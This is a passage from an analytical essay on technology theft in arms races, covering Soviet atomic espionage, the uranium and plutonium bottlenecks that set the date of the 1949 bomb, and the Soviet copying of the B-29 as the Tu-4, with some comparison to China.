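The Soviet Union had trouble turning designs into products. The Pentagon paper found that it was deficient in designing, testing and integrating advanced systems, not in basic science. Weiss describes badly organised plants with poor quality control, whose managers struggled to make products from laboratory results. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* argues that China has less of this handicap. Its factories belong to supply chains that serve companies around the world, and its students and universities take part in research everywhere, while the Soviet economy had few such contacts. China also steals for its consumer industries, which gives it more places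 to use what it takes.

Lewis explains that when Western aircraft companies set up joint production in China, they taught Chinese workers the machining tolerances and welding quality that their own plants required, and the workers could then use these skills on military aircraft. Russia agreed to let China assemble 200 Su-27 fighters from kits, and halfway through, China unveiled the J-11, a fighter that looked exactly like the Su-27. Lewis thinks that without espionage, China would have needed years longer to produce its own stealth fighter.

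People who make this argument agree that a thief needs industrial capacity but dispute how hard it is to get. If foreign companies will teach a country's workers, its government need not wait decades to build up the skill alone. But workers in joint production learn only what the foreign companies are willing to share, and Lewis noted in 2014 that China was still struggling with jet engines. His estimate for the stealth fighter is also a judgement, since there is no comparable country without the stolen files to test it against. He adds that China would have developed advanced manufacturing without espionage, and that theft may have held back its inventors.

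Theft can also change a race by slowing the leader. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026, draft) collected publicly disclosed cases of espionage against American companies, 80 percent of which benefited China. Five years after a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were each about 40 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Companies where the attempt failed showed no such decline. One of those was the paint maker Valspar, where police arrested an employee before he could deliver the files. The comparison suggests that losing the secrets caused the decline, although serious cases are probably overrepresented among those disclosed.

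The thieves' gains are harder to find. American exports in the affected industries fell by about 40 percent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of the world market rose as a result. They are cautious about these trade figures because Chinese exports were rising even in industries where the theft had failed. A country in an arms race might be content to hurt its rival without gaining market share, since a rival that spends less on research is easier to catch.

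### A prediction to test

If stolen designs change races, a country with a stolen design should finish well ahead of a country with similar industry that lacks it. For example, if two countries with comparable aircraft industries start work on the same kind of radar in 2027, and only one has the drawings of a foreign model, that country should finish its research up to five years sooner, going by the Soviet estimates. If both reach series production within a few months of each other, the drawings made little difference to the race, however many man-years the designers claim to have saved.

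The sudden loss of Soviet spies in Europe offers another test. Weiss says that Western governments used Vetrov's list of names to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and that Line X collapsed there. If stolen designs change races, Soviet projects that depended on Line X should then have slowed down compared with those supplied by the GRU, some of whose officers escaped. The Pentagon paper suggests that collection did not slow, as it forecast that collectors would meet over 5,000 requests between 1981 and 1985, up from 3,500 in the previous five years. But that forecast may rest on records from before the expulsions. The comparison would also have to separate the effect of losing the spies from the effect of the CIA's doctored goods.

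## Did secrets or uranium set the date of the first Soviet bomb?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. The design came from Los Alamos, and Yulii Khariton, the Soviet chief designer, admitted in 1992 that the bomb was "a replica of the American". But the plutonium came from a reactor and chemical plants that the Soviet Union had to build for itself, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would find the uranium to fuel the reactor. The plutonium was ready last, about seven months after the design. Without espionage, though, the design might well have been ready last. Most estimates are that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

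*The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) takes most of its dates from declassified Soviet decrees and from Arkadii Kruglov, a veteran of the nuclear industry who published its first detailed history in 1994. Holloway (2004) reviewed Kruglov's book in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* and called it an essential reference, though he thought some of its judgements were debatable.

### What the spies delivered

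The first important secret came from Britain. In July 1941 a committee of physicists known as MAUD concluded that a bomb would need about twenty-five pounds of highly enriched uranium and take two or three years to make. The Soviet agent John Cairncross almost certainly passed on the report, according to The New York Review of Books, and it reached Moscow that October. Nobody acted on it. The historian David Holloway says this was because the German army was approaching Moscow and Beria suspected a trap (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). When Kurchatov first saw the report about a year later, he concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

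When Kurchatov got his own laboratory in 1943, it had no premises or staff and hardly any uranium. According to *Sobolev of the Euler School* (2008), a study of a mathematician who worked on the project, the laboratory could do little at first except analyse secret foreign papers, check them by calculation and run a few experiments. By July 1943 Kurchatov had gone through 237 reports from the United States. Shamberg lists the subjects of most of them. Twenty-nine covered gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through very fine filters, 18 covered centrifuges, 61 covered reactors, and 55 covered the chemistry of uranium, including how to make the pure metal. Only ten dealt with the design of a uranium bomb, while more than two-thirds of the 237 were about producing material for a bomb.

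The bomb design came mainly from Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had settled in Britain and joined its bomb research in 1941. He approached the Soviet embassy in London himself and refused payment. By the end of 1944 he was at Los Alamos, and he warned the Soviets that plutonium fissions spontaneously at a high rate. This ruled out using plutonium in the simplest kind of bomb, in which a gun fires one piece of fissile material into another, because stray neutrons would start the reaction too early and the plutonium would blow itself apart with little effect. Implosion avoids this problem by using conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core quickly until a chain reaction runs through it. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the spontaneous fission was completely new to Kurchatov's physicists, who had no plutonium and so could not measure it themselves.

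In June 1945 Fuchs sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which included a sketch, a list of components and the important dimensions, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, had separately told Soviet intelligence about the laboratory and its work on implosion in late 1944. A second source was useful because Beria suspected a trap. The American government never prosecuted Hall, and his role became widely known only in the mid-1990s, after it released decoded Soviet cables.

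Some of the spying yielded much less. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over a sample of uranium-233, another fissile isotope. But according to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021), Soviet espionage in Canada produced nothing of direct relevance to weapons design.

Khariton's team spent a long time checking Fuchs's description by experiment and calculation before deciding to copy it. Accounts differ on how complete it was. Carnegie Quarterly credits Fuchs with key information on implosion, while Shamberg writes that the designers had no information on how to detonate the charge. Either way, Soviet engineers had to design the explosive lenses, the shaped blocks that focus the shock wave on the core. The theft saved time, and Khariton later defended the decision to copy on the ground that a proven design also made the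 first test more likely to succeed.

### Finding the first fifty tons

Kurchatov's first reactor, F-1, needed nearly fifty tons of very pure uranium metal. *An Early History of Heavy Water* recounts that before the war he sent young colleagues to photographic shops in Leningrad to buy uranium nitrate. The Soviet government ordered the creation of a uranium industry in November 1942, but in April 1945 the mines still had only 565 workers, including the builders. Donkeys and occasionally camels carried ore down from the Pamir mountains. In December 1944 Soviet chemists produced their first ingot of pure uranium, weighing just over a kilogram.

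The uranium for the F-1 reactor came from Germany. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton searched what remained of the German atomic project and found about a hundred tons of uranium compounds, some of which the Germans had taken from Belgium. According to Khariton, Kurchatov said the find saved a year in building the reactor. American troops had already removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from Saxony and Thuringia, regions due to pass to Soviet control. That oxide contained about 850 tons of uranium, nearly as much as the 918 tons Shamberg records from Soviet and East European mines for 1946 to 1948.

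F-1 also needed about 400 tons of pure graphite to slow the neutrons, but a Moscow electrode factory had a suitable process by August 1945. The uranium metal took longer. A plant near Moscow made it between June and November 1946, and Kurchatov started the reactor on 25 December with 45 tons of it. Uranium clearly set the date of this first step.

### The attempt to withhold materials

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had tried to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium. The Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body, bought ore abroad, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Gordin says in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Groves claimed in December 1945 that it controlled about 90 percent of the uranium and thorium supply.

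The important word is "known". Before the war, people had used uranium mainly to make a yellow pigment, so few had looked for it. In 1946 the Soviets found very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany. Shamberg gives the supply from there and the rest of Eastern Europe, and from the mines in Soviet Central Asia, in tons of uranium:

| Year | Eastern Europe | Soviet Central Asia | Total |
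|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 60.3 | no figure | at least 60.3 |
| 1947 | 209.0 | 66.0 | 275.0 |
| 1948 | 446.9 | 135.7 | 582.6 |
| 1949 | 978.5 | 200.3 | 1,178.8 |
| 1950 | 1,623.2 | 258.1 | 1,881.3 |

About three-quarters of the uranium supply in 1947 came from outside the Soviet Union, and the share rose after that. Soviet ore was so poor that workers processed about 2,700 tons of it for every ton of uranium that year. A company would have struggled to make money from such ore, but Stalin had told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, the atomic project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

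Groves had more success with heavy water, an alternative to graphite for slowing neutrons. Khariton had calculated that a heavy-water reactor would need only 2.5 tons of uranium oxide, but it would also need 15 tons of heavy water, and the Soviet Union had two or three kilograms. The Soviets chose graphite for their first reactor partly because Groves restricted heavy-water exports. A graphite reactor required far more uranium, so the restriction made the uranium shortage worse. Even with freer American exports, 15 tons of heavy water would have been hard to obtain during the war.

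American intelligence also found what looked like another chokepoint. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from the former I.G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day. Trucks took it to Berlin every afternoon in boxes addressed to Zaporozhe in Ukraine. Lowenhaupt, who worked in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section, recalls in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that his colleagues had been waiting for such a lead. Chemists use calcium to strip the other elements from uranium compounds, leaving uranium metal, though the engineer thought it was for slowing neutrons. Two atoms of calcium can free one atom of uranium, so the plant's daily output could yield at most about one and a half tons of uranium, which suggested a large programme.

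The calcium was easier to trace than to stop. Bitterfeld was under Soviet occupation, so Western governments could not block its output by refusing export licences. They could hope to sabotage the plant or withhold foreign equipment it needed, but the supply of uranium metal kept growing. The Soviets had already made the uranium for F-1 when the engineer came forward.

The ore purchases and the seizure in Saxony probably delayed the Soviet bomb, and Gordin thinks the uranium shortage significantly hampered the project. These measures did not prevent the bomb because uranium was not rare and the Soviet army occupied the mountains where much of it lay. They also drove Stalin to prospect on a scale he might not have attempted if he could have bought ore.

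### From uranium to plutonium

Even with enough uranium, the project needed a reactor big enough to turn some of it into plutonium. Engineers began designing reactor A in March 1946, nine months before F-1 started, and built it near Chelyabinsk in the Urals. About 45,000 people worked on the site in 1947 and 1948, most of them prisoners. The reactor started in June 1948 and reached its full power of 100 megawatts on the 22nd.

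The first reactor then broke down repeatedly. Its operators shut it down for major repairs in January 1949 and restarted it at the end of March. Holloway recalled in 2018 that it had closed for a year, but these dates, which come from Shamberg, fit better with the arrival of enough plutonium for a bomb by August 1949.

Without the breakdowns, the reactor could have made the plutonium quite quickly. A reactor of this kind makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. At full power, reactor A would have produced five kilograms, enough for one weapon according to Shamberg, in about seven weeks. It had been running on and off for seven months when it closed for repairs.

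Chemists also had to extract the plutonium, which made up about 0.01 percent of the uranium that came out of the reactor. To get five kilograms, they had to dissolve about fifty tons of intensely radioactive metal, which Shamberg's figures imply took some 580 tons of nitric acid. The extraction plant began work at the end of 1948 and delivered its first product in February 1949. Another plant turned the plutonium solution into metal. It produced its first piece, weighing 8.7 grams, on 14 April and finished the bomb's two hemispheres at the beginning of August, less than four weeks before the test.

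### Which was ready last

The designers worked at KB-11, the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, in the closed town of Sarov. A decree of June 1946 required them to build experimental bombs by September 1947. They missed that date, and in February 1948 the government blamed the novelty of the work and set a new deadline of March 1949 for the plutonium bomb. Shamberg reports that they had solved all the design problems by January 1949. They then ran tests until August.

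The model of design and building time can reasonably start from Stalin's decree of 20 August 1945, which turned a small research effort into a crash programme. From then, the copied design took about three years and five months (d), and the plutonium took almost four years (C). The two jobs ran largely in parallel, so the plutonium set the 1949 date, and a better copy of the American drawings would have made little difference to it.

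But the designers may have worked more slowly because they knew the plutonium would be late. They might have shortened their tests between January and August if a core had been waiting. The two jobs also depended on each other, since KB-11 settled the mass of the plutonium charge only in July 1948, after experiments. If the plutonium had arrived in 1947, as the first plan required, the designers would have held up the bomb.

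The choice of design also depended on the material. Holloway says that if highly enriched uranium had been available earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a uranium gun bomb, which needs no implosion. The first test would then not have required the most valuable drawings from Fuchs.

### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet designers also developed a bomb of their own, which gives an idea of how long they would have taken without Fuchs. They began experiments on it in the spring of 1948 and tested it successfully in September 1951. It weighed little more than half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. If an original design would have been ready only in September 1951, D was about six years. In that case the plutonium would still have been ready in four, so the design would have set the date, and the theft saved two years.

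That figure is probably too high for the design alone. Khariton and his colleague Yurii Smirnov wrote that copying the American bomb had forced the team to slow work on its own design. Without the copy, the Soviet design might have been ready in 1950, which would mean the drawings saved about a year. It might even have been ready before the plutonium, in which case the drawings saved no time. But a team with no American design to fall back on might have tried something cruder first and lost months to a failed test.

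Published estimates fall within or a little above this range. The Kurchatov Institute scientists whose estimate appears earlier thought that intelligence saved about a year. Shamberg found the same figure for the American design in several Russian publications. Carnegie Quarterly's summary of Holloway's book gives 1951 or 1952 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb without intelligence, which implies a saving of about one and a half to three years. That estimate is based on the strength of Soviet physics, since Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had worked out many of the conditions for a chain reaction before the German invasion.

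The people who made these claims had their own interests. In the 1990s two former intelligence officers, Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, credited the Soviet bomb mainly to espionage, which outraged the physicists. Khariton publicly acknowledged the American design but insisted that the stolen papers alone could produce nothing. Most surprisingly, the Russian foreign intelligence service stated in 1994 that its predecessors had played a subsidiary part. That statement deserves some attention because it plays down the agency's own success, although the agency may have wanted to end a quarrel with the country's scientists.

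Western forecasts offer another estimate of when the Soviets would have built a bomb without theft, since, as Gordin points out, none explicitly took the spying into account. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that several countries could build a bomb in about five years, and Leo Szilard had told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six. Both forecasts meant 1951, the same date as the first original Soviet design. This agreement is suggestive, but Gordin warns that many people who gave similar numbers were predicting different things.

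### Why Groves expected twenty years

Groves's estimates were much further off. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five years of major effort for the industrial problems, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would take five to twenty years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years, "more likely the latter", if they worked in complete secrecy.

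Groves's September figures were more accurate than his conclusion. His three years for science and five for industry add up to eight only if industry waits for the scientists. If both start together, the bomb takes five years, which gives a date of autumn 1950, about a year after the actual test. On these figures, even a spy who delivered all the science would not have changed that date, because the industrial work would still have taken five years.

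Knowing about the ore purchases misled Groves. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets generally forecast a later Soviet bomb, and only a few insiders knew how much uranium the Trust controlled. Groves also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers and did not expect Stalin to put an impoverished country's resources into one project. As he had predicted, uranium shortages and damaged industry caused most of the Soviet delay, but Stalin overcame them by using prison labor and stripping factories in Eastern Europe.

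In September 1948, when reactor A had been running for three months, the CIA forecast that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1950 at the earliest and probably in mid-1953. This was little changed from October 1946, when American intelligence had forecast a date between 1950 and 1953. The test came nearly four years before the CIA's probable date. The office that produced these estimates had a poor reputation on many subjects, and repeated investigations criticised it before the agency abolished it in late 1950 (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

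### Did the spies speed up the plants?

A defender of espionage can reply that this is the wrong saving to count. Most of the reports Kurchatov read in 1943 concerned reactors, isotope separation and uranium chemistry. He wrote at the time that they let his scientists bypass many very labour-intensive phases of the work. If the spies also cut C, the plutonium would have come even later without them, so its arriving last does not show how valuable the secrets were.

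There is some evidence that stolen documents sped up Soviet production of uranium metal. Soviet specialists boasted that they had solved the problem of making the metal in six months, against 23 months in the United States, and access to 55 reports on uranium chemistry might explain a saving of that size. But the Soviets also had Nikolaus Riehl, who had worked on uranium metal for the German project and helped to set up its production near Moscow. Lowenhaupt notes in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* that the Germans already had experience of casting the metal. Stalin's government later made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour, its highest civilian honour. Nobody has separated his contribution from that of the documents, and he had the practical skill that documents tend to leave out.

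It is harder to argue that spies sped up gaseous diffusion. Soviet scientists had 29 secret reports on it by mid-1943, and at the end of 1945 they obtained the Smyth Report, the published official American history of the bomb. Shamberg says the Smyth Report led them to choose diffusion as their main method of enrichment. They knew that it worked and roughly what it required. Yet when the first machines started in 1948, they broke down, the gas decomposed inside them, and almost no enriched uranium reached the end of the plant. Even after repairs, the plant produced uranium enriched to only 75 percent, and another plant had to finish the enrichment with a 6,000-ton magnet. The Soviet government had wanted a uranium bomb by December 1949, but Holloway says there was no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

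The stolen design also did not get the Soviets from a first reactor to a first bomb faster than the Americans. The Americans started their first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, two years and seven and a half months later. The Soviets took two years and eight months from F-1 to their test, although they had Fuchs's description of the bomb from the beginning. Both countries had to build a production reactor and extract plutonium in that time. But without help, a country that had just lost some 27 million people in a war might have taken much longer, so matching the American pace may be a sign that the intelligence was useful.

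The espionage did little to increase the number of bombs. KB-11 produced its first few in 1950 and put them in storage rather than giving them to the armed forces. The bomber meant to carry them was the Tu-4, a copy of the B-29. In 1953 the Soviet Union had about a hundred nuclear charges and the United States had 1,169. To build more, the Soviets had to add reactors, which they did in 1950, 1951 and 1952.

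### What the archives could settle

Holloway wrote his book before President Yeltsin's government began to declassify the Soviet bomb project's papers. He now thinks the sources on the project's first decade are extensive, and says they would change some details of his account but not the fundamental story. These sources may be good enough to answer narrower questions about dates.

Comparing monthly plutonium figures for the first half of 1949 with KB-11's test records would show whether the designers were waiting for plutonium. If the explosive lenses and the neutron source that starts the chain reaction had passed their final tests by the spring, plutonium set the date. If those parts were still failing in July, the design work and the plutonium were finished at almost the same time. In that case a better stolen design could have saved a few weeks at most, because the plutonium hemispheres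 were not ready until August.

The effect on the plants is harder to trace, but Kurchatov wrote dated assessments of the intelligence he received, which historians could compare with the decisions that fixed the design of reactor A and the extraction plant. If a plan changed within weeks of a report, and earlier Soviet experiments had not already cast doubt on the plan, that would be good evidence that espionage shortened construction. If the engineers had usually chosen a method before the report arrived, the intelligence mainly gave them confidence. The records of KB-11's original design would help with the rest of the estimate, especially if they include a schedule from 1946 or 1947 for a bomb that did not use Fuchs's drawings.

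## What copying the B-29 demanded of Soviet factories

While Kurchatov was searching for uranium, the Soviet aircraft industry was copying the bomber that would later carry his bomb. Its engineers had three complete American B-29s to fly, measure and take apart, which gave them far more to work with than a spy's description. Even so, it took almost two years to fly a copy, the Tu-4, and about four to equip whole regiments with it.

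### How the bombers arrived

The Soviet Union asked several times for B-29s under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its wartime allies. Washington always refused, even in 1943, when Soviet officials slipped the bomber into a long list of other aircraft. This account comes from the curator Von Hardesty's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, in Smithsonian magazine, which relies heavily on Leonid Kerber, an engineer on the project. Soviet intelligence already had manuals, photographs and stolen technical papers on the B-29, but nobody had tried to build one from them.

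On 29 July 1944 a B-29 with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Its captain expected the Soviets, allies against Germany, to repair and refuel it. But the Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan and did not want to provoke it, so the Soviets interned the crew and kept the aircraft. Two more B-29s landed in November and a fourth crashed nearby. The crews left through Iran in early 1945. Keeping the aircraft was legal under international law, according to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, which runs Canada's national science museums.

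A naval test pilot, Semyon Reidel, read the onboard manuals with an English dictionary, relabelled every switch and began test flights in January 1945. The head of the Soviet navy then sent Moscow an enthusiastic report on the bomber's light alloys, pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns, radar and supercharged engines, none of which Soviet industry could make.

Andrei Tupolev, the leading Soviet designer of large aircraft, was already working on a heavy bomber, the Samolet 64, when Stalin cancelled it and ordered a copy of the B-29 on 22 June 1945. The Federation of American Scientists gives the Samolet 64's planned range as 6,500 kilometres with four tons of bombs, and Tupolev believed it could outdo the B-29. But it was behind schedule and lacked bombing and navigation equipment, according to Walter Boyne's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009). Tupolev could design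 the airframe, but dozens of other institutes would have had to develop the equipment. The B-29s came with a full set that already worked together.

### From one aircraft to 40,000 drawings

Tupolev first inspected the aircraft he had chosen for dismantling, the General H. H. Arnold Special, on the night of 10 July 1945. He kept a second B-29 on the ground as a reference and left the third flying. His teams took the Arnold Special apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They numbered, weighed, measured, photographed and described each part, and analysed what it was made of. Then they assigned it to a design team, which had to work out how Soviet industry could make it.

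Hardesty counts 105,000 parts and 40,000 drawings. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* gives the same figures, but it is a 2001 report on his research, not an independent source. Some accounts give 105,000 as the number of drawings, but that is almost certainly the number of parts. It makes sense that an aircraft with many identical parts would need fewer drawings than parts. About a thousand draughtsmen produced the drawings. The factory at Kazan, on the Volga, received its manufacturing drawings in April 1946, nine months after the dismantling began, according to Nuclear Companion, a website on nuclear history. Each draughtsman had therefore finished about one drawing a week.

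Stalin insisted on an exact copy because he expected one change to lead to others. Gilli and Gilli's point about complexity suggests he was right. An aircraft's 105,000 parts can form about 5.5 billion pairs, and Boeing had already found and fixed many of the pairs that caused trouble. Soviet engineers benefited from those fixes as long as they didn't change the parts. Suppliers lobbied for their own products, but Tupolev usually held them to the American sample.

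Tupolev's team copied even a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colours of the interior paint. Kerber told Hardesty in 1991 that they did this so that Beria's police could not accuse them of ignoring Stalin's order. Tupolev was willing to depart from the original on parts that mattered more.

### Inches and millimetres

American factories worked in inches and Soviet ones in millimetres, and the sources disagree about whether Tupolev converted the B-29's measurements. Hardesty writes that Tupolev decided not to because it would take too long, but later lists the use of the metric system among Stalin's major concessions. Boyne writes that the measurements were converted on every drawing.

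According to Military Review's *The first Soviet strategic bomber Tu-4*, a popular article translated from Russian, much of the B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and no Soviet plant had the rollers or gauges to produce that. The engineers considered 1.6 millimetres, but the aerodynamicists worried about the weight. The structural engineers could not guarantee the strength at 1.5 millimetres. So the team chose a Soviet thickness between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres for each part, according to the load it had to bear.

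Soviet cable makers copied the cross-sections of the B-29's electrical wire after a long argument. The nearest larger Soviet sizes would have made the wiring 8 to 10 percent heavier, and the nearest smaller ones lost too much voltage. The drawings most likely used metric figures, with Soviet sizes where they were adequate and American sizes elsewhere.

The story about the skin may be slightly oversimplified. Rounding up to 1.6 millimetres would have made the sheet less than 1 percent thicker, a small change to justify recalculating an entire airframe. The rolling mills may have supplied only certain thicknesses. The finished Tu-4 weighed only about 1 percent more than the B-29, although engineers had reconsidered the strength of many aluminium parts.

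### What the factories had to learn

Tupolev drew on 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. Because a designer had little power over another ministry's factories, he persuaded the government to make a senior official in each ministry, often a deputy minister, responsible for delivery. Anyone who missed a deadline had to explain it to Beria. A dispatcher filled out four cards for every part on order, and displays on two floors of Tupolev's offices showed the state of each major component and the name of the manager responsible.

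The hardest parts to copy came from industries other than aircraft building. American chemical companies had supplied plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants that Soviet chemists had to identify and then learn to make. The B-29's gunners sat in pressurised cabins and aimed the gun turrets by remote control. A gunner could be almost 30 metres from his guns while firing at a target only 300 to 400 metres away, so an analogue computer corrected the aim for the difference in position. The designer I.I. Toropov reproduced this system, which Western observers had thought was beyond Soviet industry. Soviet engineers also copied the radar bombsight.

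Where Soviet industry already had a good equivalent, the engineers generally used it. They replaced the B-29's machine guns with Soviet cannon. They also chose a Soviet engine, the ASh-73TK, because Arkady Shvetsov's design bureau had been developing American Wright engines under licence for years. Ingenium notes that the engine's cylinders resembled those of an American engine already built in the Soviet Union. But Soviet industry was far behind in turbochargers, carburettors, magnetos and heat-resistant bearings, so its factories copied those American parts unchanged, according to Military Review. Soviet industry therefore learned more from these parts than from those it had more freedom to alter.

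Soviet industry failed to solve some problems in time. Its factories could not make tyres large enough for the landing gear, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus. The Soviet government also tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes in 1946. The tyres could have become a chokepoint if the United States had controlled its surplus stores more closely.

A passenger version, the Tu-70, shows how far the factories lagged behind the designers. Tupolev's bureau designed a new fuselage for it and attached the wings and tail of the dismantled B-29. It flew in November 1946, six months before the first Tu-4 bomber, because Soviet plants did not have to make those parts. The Kazan plant was still installing new machine tools and jigs, the frames that hold parts in place during assembly. Thousands of its workers were learning new skills and working 12 to 14 hours a day. The first Tu-4 left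 the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May.

Western experts underestimated Soviet factories, much as Groves had. When a German newspaper reported in November 1946 that the Soviets were building copies of the B-29, most experts dismissed the report. Three Tu-4s flew over a Moscow air show in August 1947, and foreign observers assumed they were the three B-29s the Soviets had interned. Then a fourth aircraft appeared, the Tu-70, which had an airliner's fuselage, so the observers had to accept that the Soviets were building their own.

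### The engine Britain sold

The Soviet Union obtained its best early jet engine more easily than the B-29. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviets the Nene and a smaller engine, the Derwent. Soviet engineers took the engines apart and produced copies, which they called the RD-45 and the RD-500.

Again the difficulty was making the parts, especially the turbine blades, which spin at high speed in gas so hot that ordinary steel would stretch or crack. Rolls-Royce made them from a nickel alloy, so Soviet metallurgists had to work out its composition, produce it in quantity and learn to machine it accurately. A Tupolev jet bomber flew with Soviet-made copies in the spring of 1948, about a year and a half after the sale. That was a little quicker than the Tu-4, though an engine is a much smaller job than a bomber. By 1949 Vladimir Klimov's design bureau had raised the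 Nene's thrust by about a fifth, which required some understanding of how the engine worked.

The Nene also gave the Soviet Union a better return than the B-29, because it was among the most powerful jet engines in the world when Britain sold it. The Soviets copied it and used it in the MiG-15 fighter, which outclassed most Western fighters when it appeared over Korea in November 1950. The MiG-15 shot down American B-29s, which showed how vulnerable piston-engined bombers were, including the one the Soviets had copied at great expense.

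### How useful was the Tu-4?

The first Tu-4s had many faults. Engines overheated, propellers ran out of control and landing gear failed to extend. On one test flight an engine caught fire, and nine of the eleven crew parachuted from the aircraft before the fire went out and the pilot landed safely. Some of these faults came from the original design, since early B-29s also suffered engine fires and propeller failures, but others came from Soviet manufacture. Testing the first twenty aircraft took about two years.

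Accounts differ on how many Tu-4s the Soviet Union built. The usual figure is 847, which Nuclear Companion attributes to a Russian historian, but the project's chief designer thought the total was nearly 1,000. The site also reproduces figures that the aviation writer Nikolay Yakubovich took from Russian economic archives:

| Year | Kazan | Kuibyshev | Moscow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
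| 1949 | 120 | 41 | 0 | 161 |
| 1950 | 177 | 108 | 27 | 312 |
| 1951 | 191 | 150 | 80 | 421 |
| 1952 | 150 | 166 | 52 | 368 |
| 1953 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Total | 655 | 481 | 160 | 1,296 |

The higher figure is more convincing, because the Kazan factory's own count of 644 and a separate estimate of 480 for Kuibyshev already add up to 1,124, far more than 847. Hardesty gives a similar figure to the lower one, 845, but in a passage about the size of the fleet during the Korean War, so it may count the aircraft in service at one time rather than all those built.

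On these figures, more than 60 percent of the Tu-4s left the factory in 1951 or later. The B-29 had first flown in September 1942 and entered combat in June 1944, and American factories had built nearly 4,000 by 1946. The United States first flew the B-47, a swept-wing jet bomber, in December 1947, seven months after the first Tu-4 flew. The Soviet Union was therefore about seven years behind in quantity production of a bomber that the United States was already replacing.

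The Tu-4 also lacked the range to attack most of the United States and return. Hardesty writes that it could threaten New York or Chicago only on a one-way flight. But it could reach Western Europe and Japan, and in 1950 the Soviet air force had nine regiments of 32 bombers each. According to Ingenium, without the copy, Soviet commanders did not expect to have a heavy bomber of their own until the early 1950s. The copy therefore saved perhaps two or three years, though this estimate relies on a forecast made before anyone had built the alternative.

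Those years mattered more than the aircraft's performance suggests. The Tu-4 could barely reach its targets in the United States, but the Americans still had to spend heavily to defend against a possible attack. Hardesty credits the Tu-4 and its successors with prompting them to set up Nike anti-aircraft missiles and new radar-guided guns.

### Did copying modernise the industry?

Boyne argues that the Tu-4 mattered most because it brought the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to its smallest suppliers, into the modern age. Hardesty agrees, although he adds that Soviet technology remained inferior. This is the best argument that copying can build industrial capacity as well as use it up.

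Soviet factories had to match the American sample and couldn't negotiate a lower standard. Soviet designers had often produced good prototypes, but the production aircraft fell short. In wartime, factories could build tens of thousands of simple attack aircraft with largely unskilled workers. A B-29 part, however, had to match the sample in weight and quality, and Tupolev rejected it if it did not. An industry learns more from having to meet such a standard than from reading about it. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet rocket programme, later made ministries answer for parts in the same way.

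The same factories then moved on to jets and turboprops. Kazan began building the Tu-16 jet bomber in 1953, and the Moscow plant began building the M-4 in 1954. In 1955 Kuibyshev began building the Tu-95, a long-range turboprop developed from a series of enlarged Tu-4s. All three bombers were far more capable than the Tu-4, which had prepared the factories to build them.

However, the evidence for this view is weaker than its popularity suggests. Boyne and Hardesty come from the same American museum, and Hardesty's main witness was a colleague of Tupolev who had reason to admire the project. Neither compares the industry's progress with what the same 900 factories and institutes would have learned by spending those years on Tupolev's own bomber or on jets. Soviet engineers were also learning from the Nene, captured German designs and German specialists, and nobody has worked out what each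 contributed.

Factory space was scarce, and the Tu-4 may have displaced a jet bomber. The jet bomber that flew with Soviet-made Rolls-Royce engines in 1948 won approval for production, but Soviet industry lacked the factory space to build it. In those same years the government was converting a second and then a third plant to the Tu-4. Other aircraft also needed factories, though, so this doesn't prove that the Tu-4 took the jet bomber's place.

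On balance, the 1945 decision to copy the B-29 looks sound. The Soviet Union had no modern heavy bomber and lacked the equipment to complete one, and copying forced a wide range of industries to learn at once. The later expansion of production is harder to defend. By 1949 the Kazan factory already knew how to build the aircraft, and the Moscow plant, which started production in 1950, built only 160 before changing to the M-4. The best argument for the expansion is that the Moscow workers gained experience with large bombers before they had to build a jet bomber.

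China received about 25 finished Tu-4s from the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. The planes gave China its first credible bomber force, and its engineers later fitted some with turboprop engines. But Chinese factories had not had to roll the sheet, make the turbochargers or match the other parts to an American sample, so China got the bombers without the industrial training that had been the most lasting benefit of copying the B-29.

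## How smuggled textile machinery took root in America

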